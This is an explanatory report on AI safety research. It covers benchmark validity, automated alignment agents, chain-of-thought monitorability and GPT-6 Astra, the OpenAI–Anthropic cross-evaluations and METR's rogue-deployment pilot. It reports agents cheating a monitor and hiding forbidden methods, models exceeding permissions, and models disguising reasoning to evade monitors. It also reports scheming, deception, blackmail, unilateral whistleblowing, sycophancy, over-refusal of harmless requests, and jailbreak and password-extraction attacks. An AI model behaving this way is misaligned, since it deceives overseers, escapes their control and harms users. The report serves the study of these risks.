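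Small choices in how to score a test can change the result. A model is calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though it isn't. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

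The results cast doubt on part of the count of company papers. The largest category, with 31 of the 80 papers, was improving human feedback, and benchmarks of human preference are among those that track capability. Excluding the whole category would reduce the count to 49. That would be too harsh, since the category includes ways of supervising models whose work people cannot check, but the total depends heavily on whether the category is included.

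In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion summary of *Safetywashing*, a reader objected that the correlations between capability and safety benchmark scores reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a safety benchmark could track capability even if capability did nothing to improve safety. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

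One author agreed that the correlations do not show cause and might not hold for later models. He defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that will persist, and thought the method worked best on models trained in similar ways. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a warning sign, but it weakens the advice to leave highly correlated problems to capability researchers. The authors acknowledge that a benchmark may track capability because it fails to capture the safety problem it was meant to measure, in which case the score would rise while the problem remained.

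Later work suggests that this happens often. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing, such as bias, should rank the models in a similar order, but agreement between safety benchmarks was often weak. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, which is meant to measure bias, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is also often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

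*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among benchmarks for AI agents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge, in which a model reviews records of what agents did, it cleared only 4% of the harmless records, the lowest share of any model. The AgentHarm score does not distinguish between refusing a harmful task and failing at it, so a weak model can look safe.

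R-Judge also has a flaw, in that a program that called every record unsafe would score higher on its main measure, F1, than five of the 21 models did. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The program would score 2π/(1 + π), where π is the proportion of records that are unsafe. With π at 52.7%, that is 0.69.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with correlations from small samples, including their own. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off strongly across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

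A company can raise its safety scores without making its models safer, and two companies can report on the same kind of safety but measure different things. More research would help most if some of it went into better measurements, because researchers need them to tell whether their other work is succeeding.

### Whether people or ideas are scarcer

Extra money helps only if it buys something in short supply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that researchers are scarce, because they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents to work on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* presented the work as a test of whether language models could help alignment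 research keep up with capabilities.

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

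The score is the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark has closed 75% of its gap. The program took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve. It rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general capabilities, and a monitor blocked agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the benchmarks. Comparing two versions of the same model avoids one of the problems described in *Safetywashing*, because nobody can raise the score by using a bigger model.

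The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and they took 6.4 hours on average to get there. At about $4 per agent per hour, running five Claude agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

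Anthropic reports in its summary that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 85% is the average of the best methods from several automated runs, while the 20% is the average for six people's ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so one person's idea must have closed well over half of the gap.

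Chen and colleagues do not treat the human results as a direct comparison either. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier laboratories, with stronger incentives and more time, might have done better. They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

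The experiment also tested whether the agents lacked ideas. In 30 runs the agents started from a person's proposal, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, but the agents in both had read the published research and so had human ideas to draw on. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they tried this only once. The agents seem to be good at developing published ideas, but it is unclear how well they would do on a problem with no literature.

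Agents can also cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. Some tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the study's reported results came from these attempts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Claude still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

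Chen and colleagues first called their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the title now limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. This matters because the agents need a benchmark to work towards, and the most worrying faults may not have one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated research on such tasks could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it was not, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

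More automated labour would therefore speed up work on faults that researchers can already measure, but would help much less with faults they cannot yet measure. It could also make computing power the main constraint. In the August experiment, 150 half-hour attempts took 75 hours on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only after agents have worked for days. If each attempt needed a five-day run on one chip, 150 attempts would take 18,000 hours. Safety teams would then need the kind of computing budget that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received.

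## Whether competition erodes readable model reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is one of the few ways to see what it is planning before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) warned that developers could lose this ability through choices that make commercial sense for each of them. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but they wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

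### Why written reasoning can reveal intent

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layers below it, and nothing passes back down. To use a late layer's result as the starting point for more calculation, a model has to write tokens and read them back in. A model with 80 layers can take about 80 steps in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence is about 80,000 steps. A model therefore has to use its written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough.

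People can usually follow a model's written reasoning because models learn in pre-training to use words much as people do, though the text could in principle be a private code. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it, which lets a monitor notice some further misbehaviour. But training could remove this tendency.

A chatbot's written reasoning can be revealing because developers usually score only the final answer. The reasoning has to lead to a good score, but it doesn't have to look helpful and harmless as the answer does. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in which models that were about to cheat or cause damage wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. Reasoning has also revealed when a model was pretending to share its developers' goals, and when a fault in a test had distorted the results.

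A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than an incriminating one. If a model's reasoning shows no sign of a plan to sabotage a project, that is some reassurance when the sabotage would take long planning, but very little when the model could do it in one step. Korbak and colleagues thought many of the worst harms would need extended reasoning, but called this an open question. Models will be able to do more harm without much reasoning as people trust them with more important tasks.

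Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning it leaves out or misstates what led to the answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint that gives away an answer to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning was unfaithful. Korbak and colleagues cite several studies, including one from Anthropic, as evidence that written reasoning is incomplete. They still think it is worth monitoring, since a monitor can catch a harmful plan without a full account of how the model reached it. Most tests of faithfulness used simple questions, which the model may have been able to answer without written reasoning.

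### What makes reasoning harder to read

More reinforcement learning could make models' reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Training favored text that people could understand when people wrote or judged most of the data. If an automatic check scores only the answer, the reasoning just has to help the model reach a high-scoring answer, whether or not people can understand it. In some earlier experiments, language models trained this way drifted away from legible English.

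Scoring the reasoning itself can do more damage. Suppose honest work on a training task earns 0.6 points on average, while a cheat that the grader misses earns 1, whether or not the model's reasoning mentions it. Training then gives no advantage to hiding the cheat. If the developer subtracts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, open cheating earns 0, honest work still earns 0.6, and silent cheating still earns 1. Training will then favour silent cheating, and the developer will see less evidence of cheating even though it continues.

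Hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, as OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend, removes this direct pressure but leaves some indirect pressure. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can also affect the reasoning. If human raters can see the reasoning, it may influence how they rate the answers. Monitoring can have a similar effect over several training runs, because if developers use a monitor to find and fix the tasks on which models cheat, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the monitor missed.

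Some designs let a model do more reasoning without writing anything. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If 28 of a model's 80 layers run twice, the model can take 108 steps between tokens instead of 80, or 35% more. Each pass produces a list of numbers that the next pass can use but people cannot read, which researchers call "neuralese". A model that loops a little still does most of its long reasoning in text, but one that looped hundreds of times might not need text to reason at all.

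### What the joint paper asked for, and who would pay

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose a design without readable reasoning would explain that decision in the system card. They also asked researchers to study how much training pressure readable reasoning can survive, whether models can deliberately disguise their reasoning, and how to build better monitors.

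The paper did not recommend that developers promise to keep reasoning readable, on the grounds that a firm promise might rule out a better approach, such as training the reasoning directly in a way that made models much safer. It also took no position on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but a company worried about embarrassment or lawsuits might then train the reasoning to look respectable.

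This left each company to weigh readability against performance on its own. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If computing accounts for 40% of the price of a model's output, a developer that halved its computing costs could charge 20% less and make the same profit on each token. OpenAI cut the price of its flagship by the same percentage in November 2026. A rival that kept the more readable design would have to accept lower profits or risk losing customers. Less readable reasoning also makes distillation harder, because competitors cannot copy steps that the model never wrote down.

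As with other precautions, a developer that forgoes an unreadable design bears the cost alone, but it keeps some of the benefit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. A company that sells agents would also want to know why one of them had deleted a customer's files. Developers therefore have a stronger private reason to keep reasoning readable than to publish safety findings that mostly help others. That reason may be enough if an unreadable design is 5% cheaper, but it is much less likely to be enough if the design is 50% cheaper.

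In January, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) turned much of the paper into recommended industry norms. Developers would build standard tests and report the results with their models. They might also forgo a small gain in capability if it made the reasoning unreadable. The brief offers less guidance on large gains, which a rival would be most tempted to take.

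### Measurements before GPT-6 Astra

Researchers needed a way to measure readability before they could tell whether it was declining. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains what the reader would need to reach the answer). Any capable language model can rate both from a standard prompt, so developers can track them at little expense. Neither directly measures whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

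OpenAI tested that more directly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, introduced 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind them, divide the evaluations into three types:

- Intervention: researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
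- Process: the model gets a problem that it can solve in only a few ways, and the monitor has to identify which one it used.
- Outcome-property: the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the finished work has some property, such as code that cheats its tests.

Early results were fairly reassuring. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the reasoning got shorter and monitorability fell. This was an early sign of trouble, since a more capable model can do more tasks with little reasoning.

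In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities measured how well models could control their written reasoning when told to. In a typical task, a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' difficulty as a reason for confidence in monitoring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning is less likely to be able to disguise it.

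Most models failed more than 90% of the time to follow instructions about their own reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. DeepSeek R1 scored lowest, at 0.1%. The Decoder gives the highest score as 36.1%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the highest score as 15.4%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. One OpenAI model used a forbidden word, noted the mistake in its reasoning and then used the word four more times.

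Among open-weight models, larger ones had more control over their reasoning. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced that control to less than a tenth of its earlier level. If this had held for later models, the training that developers were rapidly expanding would have made it harder for models to disguise their reasoning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

It did not hold for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from the system card for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with the scores from March, because models have less control over longer reasoning.

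OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says that monitorability had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol and that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI also found that the model could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to, mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The company called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research and said it also needed ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

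OpenAI compared monitors that saw a model's reasoning, its actions, or both. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models. Developers can therefore still catch an agent that does something visibly destructive. But actions alone are poor evidence of whether a model failed a test on purpose or behaved well only because it recognised the test.

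Astra was harder to monitor even when the monitor had the full context. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". This weakens some of the evidence for the claim, in the same safety overview, that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if a monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious faults and 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often. The actual loss of detection was probably smaller on coding tasks, where many faults show up in the model's actions. OpenAI also had other evidence for better alignment, such as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised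 scope.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much Astra could do without written reasoning. It measured this by how long a person would need for the hardest mathematics problems Astra could usually solve. Astra reached about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes that its general ability would suggest, according to the LessWrong commentary. AISI had little time for the test and warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

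Later evidence suggests that Astra was not an exception. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. AISI researchers had already examined this risk in May. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how developers might lose the ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents.

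### Whether the joint call changed what developers do

The clearest change since July 2025 is in measurement. OpenAI added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. In April 2026 it released most of the test data so that rivals could report results too. Since GPT-5.4, it has also reported how well its models can control their written reasoning. These steps come close to the joint paper's first two recommendations, and without them outsiders would know much less about Astra's decline.

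It is hard to say how much of this the paper caused. OpenAI researchers had already published experiments in March 2025 on monitoring reasoning and on the danger of training against a monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company has worked to preserve this kind of monitoring since its first reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted when Astra came out that he also co-wrote the paper. The paper may have described what OpenAI already intended to do and made it easier to ask the same of others.

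Disclosure is still patchy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against four indicators:

- how natural the reasoning is;
- how faithful it is;
- how well monitors detect misbehaviour;
- how much access to the reasoning helps them.

None of the three companies reported on all four.

The evidence that monitorability affects decisions is weaker. OpenAI measured a substantial decline in Astra's monitorability but released the model anyway, with monitoring for misalignment in all external use where the model operates tools. The joint paper allowed for this decision, since it asked developers only to consider monitorability alongside other evidence. But it also recommended documenting a move to a less readable design, and the public first heard about Astra's recurrent depth from a leak to The Information. Pachocki replied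 that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible and would share details of the design later.

Before that reply, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the leak was accurate, the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". No company had formally agreed to such a line. In 2025, a commenter in a forum discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had described the paper more accurately, saying it created common knowledge of the danger but committed no one to anything. That common knowledge did not prevent the technical choice about layers, but it made the choice news within days and led OpenAI's chief scientist to defend it in public.

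### Competition or technical progress

OpenAI attributes the decline to greater intelligence and denies that architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning caused it. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka broadly agrees about the architecture, and sees no evidence that looping caused the loss of monitorability. In an article translated in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he argues that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Shorter reasoning probably explains part of the decline, but it cannot explain all of it, because Astra was also less monitorable than Sol when their outputs were about the same length.

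*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability caused much of the decline but considers the drop too large for capability alone to explain. The March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced control, whereas Astra's control increased during training. Looping must also have contributed, even if OpenAI is right that it contributed little. The commentary adds that newer training data may contain many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. These arguments show that the explanation is incomplete but do not identify what is missing.

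A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki et al., 2026), supports a mixed explanation. It examined two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it controls the reasoning it writes. Some architectural changes and lower perplexity after pre-training improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on data produced by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

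Lower perplexity is ordinary technical progress that even a company with no rivals would pursue, losing some readability as a result. Developers have more choice over architecture and training data. There is little evidence so far that competition has pushed them into clearly unreadable designs, and OpenAI's restraint over looping, if Pachocki describes it correctly, is evidence against that claim. Competition probably matters more because of the time pressure it creates. A company that expects to lose customers within weeks has less time to find out why its newest model is harder to monitor, and less reason to wait for a fix.

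Several experts quoted by Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about the example it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the joint paper, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn’t go further", others might. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has since released GLM-5.4, its first flagship with a looped design. Inc. Russia reports that the model runs 28 layers twice and uses 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, because part of the calculation has moved from the text into the loops. Z.ai plans to increase the depth of its next model. The company may not have been copying OpenAI, because researchers have published work on looped transformers since 2018. But this is the kind of step-by-step adoption that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had reason to fear, and a standard limited to American companies would not stop it.

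Kokotajlo wants Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests that companies start by regularly reporting how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, with outsiders verifying the reports. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure, taken from a Google DeepMind paper, of roughly how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing anything readable. Pachocki has said that current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in computational depth. Verified reports would let rivals check claims like this without relying on leaks.

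A limit on depth would stop developers from moving long reasoning into loops, but it would not stop a better-trained model from doing more within the same number of layers. If OpenAI is right about the causes, most of the recent decline would have happened even under such a limit. One proposal in the forum debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* would instead require a developer to show that it could still monitor or audit a model, by any method, before scaling up further. If the developer failed because it had changed the architecture or trained against the chain of thought, it could undo the change. This requirement would cover every cause of decline and reward companies for finding alternatives to reading the chain of thought. It would also require enough time for testing, and AISI was unable to complete its tests of how well monitors could oversee Astra as an agent.

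## What developers learn by testing each other's models

A developer that doubts its own safety tests can ask a competitor, or an organisation that sells no models, to run others. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first major exercise of its kind between laboratories. Both companies have since replaced the models involved, so the scores are out of date, but the exercise is still a good guide to what competitors can learn about each other.

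OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface that lets outside programmers send requests to a model, and saw nothing unreleased. Each relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its own models, because they would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and people using ChatGPT or the Claude app may have had extra protection.

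### What OpenAI found in Claude

The models differed most in how they handled questions they could not answer reliably. When OpenAI asked factual questions without allowing web search, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but gave false answers more often. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

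On a set of short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. Out of 100 questions, one that refuses 70 gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that never refuses gets 50 right and 50 wrong. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the first model scores −15 and the second −50. If it does half as much harm, the scores are 7.5 and 25. Which model is better therefore depends on what people use it for. The similar ratios also suggest that the Claude models were not especially good at refusing the questions they would have got wrong, although they may have been less able to answer the questions correctly to begin with.

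Claude did best when instructions conflicted. A company that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions in a system message, and users may try to talk the model out of following them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts slightly better than o3 and much better than OpenAI's other models. In a simpler test, where users tried to extract a secret password, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100%.

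The jailbreak tests gave a less clear result. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions rephrased in the past tense, which o3 mostly resisted. They also scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini overall, but after reading the answers, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader. It often marked a polite redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success.

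The scoring method magnified the effect of such mistakes because it counted only the most harmful tenth of the results. Suppose a model resists all 1,200 attacks, but the grader wrongly marks 5% of its answers as completely harmful. Those 60 mistakes would all fall among the worst 120 results, and the model's score would drop from 1 to 0.5.

In another test, models had to act as a mathematics tutor and not give away answers. The most successful attack, which fooled all but one model, was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching. Of the two best models, Sonnet 4 was more likely to accept a claim that the rules had changed, while o3 gave in more often to appeals to authority or kindness, such as a request to help a blind student. A developer that tested only its own model could easily have missed one of these weaknesses.

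OpenAI also tested for scheming, using 13 scenarios it designed with Apollo Research. In one, an agent is given an impossible programming task and can claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. These averages don't show whether a model's scheming was concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that always schemed in one scenario and never in the other twelve would score 7.7%, the same as one that schemed 7.7% of the time in all of them.

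The written reasoning was more informative than the averages. OpenAI's researchers found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception while deceiving, which made its reasoning harder to interpret. A company benefits from learning this from a competitor, because its own monitors might have the same difficulty.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

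Anthropic relied less on fixed questions. Bowman and colleagues gave 250 short instructions to a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. From these, it improvised the user's messages and the situation around the model under test. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude judged the transcripts, which did not identify the model under test unless that model revealed its own name.

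The most serious problem was that some models cooperated with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including ones about terrorism and illegal drugs, if the system message encouraged it. A simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious still. Their caution occasionally led them to refuse harmless requests, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios for o3 and less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

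Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. The models typically disagreed at first and suggested that the user seek help, then became encouraging after the user ignored them for a few turns. A test of single questions would have missed this change. Even o3, in one conversation, helped a simulated cancer patient who believed her oncologist was poisoning her, without questioning her increasingly implausible story.

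Anthropic also tested for whistleblowing, which OpenAI had made less of a priority. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting far more water than the slums. When its managers tried to restore the hotels' advantage, it emailed the press. All the models occasionally blew the whistle, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest. Bowman and colleagues worry about this because a model could misjudge the evidence, or someone could trick it into believing there had been wrongdoing.

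In a separate set of scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the rates cannot be compared with those for Claude or the GPT models. Overall, Bowman and colleagues found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. They found concerning behaviour in every model but nothing they considered egregious.

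### Why the scores are hard to compare

Both companies designed many of their tests around their own models. OpenAI's instruction-conflict test used conversations that its human testers had found by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. OpenAI also developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around known faults in Claude. Such tests tend to make the rival look better because they don't target the rival's particular weaknesses.

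A developer's unfamiliarity with a rival's model could also make that model look worse. Anthropic used software built for Claude, which required models to write tool commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Such mistakes can lower a model's safety score or raise it, since a model that cannot operate its tools will also fail at sabotage. Anthropic's test of hidden sabotage did use OpenAI's dedicated system, but it did not preserve a model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, and Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the models' capabilities under this limitation.

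The companies did not have equal access to each other's models. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and quoted it in its report, but Anthropic could not use any test that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. If o3 had given a harmless answer for a worrying reason, Anthropic would not have known.

Bowman and colleagues also got different results from two of their own methods. When Claude improvised long scenarios, o3 cooperated with misuse less than Opus 4 did. When a second automated investigator, based on Sonnet 4, tried many short conversations and chose its own lines of attack, o3 did no better than the Claude models. If one company's results depend this much on the method, small differences between two companies' reports mean very little.

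Both companies said their scenarios were artificial and did not measure how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The results are better evidence that a behaviour is possible than of how common it is. The biases matter less for showing what is possible, since one well-documented transcript is enough to show a developer that its model can encourage a delusion.

### What the two companies did with the results

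OpenAI learned that some of its internal findings, especially the strong results of its reasoning models, held up under Anthropic's tests. It valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios because they covered situations it had not prioritised in its own tests. It also concluded that shared testing software would make future exchanges easier and suggested that government institutes in the United States and Britain could help with this.

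OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, made fewer false statements and resisted misuse better than its earlier models. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. The exchange probably caused little of this, since testing lasted until early July and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, leaving little time to change the model's training. The exchange more clearly helped improve the tests. Bowman and colleagues said that working on OpenAI's models had exposed many ways to improve their evaluations.

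They were pleased with the precedent but expected such exchanges to remain a small part of their safety testing, because coordination takes a lot of work and testers often lack experience with the other company's models. They thought it would be easier to publish the tests and let everyone use them. Anthropic has released several, including its blackmail scenarios and test of hidden sabotage.

Researchers have extended the exercise in this direction, but it is less clear whether the two companies have repeated it. In one study, participants in Anthropic's Fellows program worked with researchers at Thinking Machines to generate more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found that even models from the same company often responded very differently. Developers can run studies like this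 on a rival's public models without setting up a joint project.

Commercial disputes can threaten even that access. In August 2025, the month the joint results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The dispute was about product development, but safety testers would need the same tools.

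### METR's tests inside four companies

The 2025 exchange covered only models already on sale, although developers often use more capable models internally before releasing them. METR studied such internal models in a pilot in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR mainly wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

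METR examined whether the agents were capable of this, whether they might try it, and whether the companies would stop them. To assess capability, it combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

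To judge whether agents might try, METR collected incidents from published safety reports, its own tests, and private accounts from the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken such drastic action to gain long-term power.

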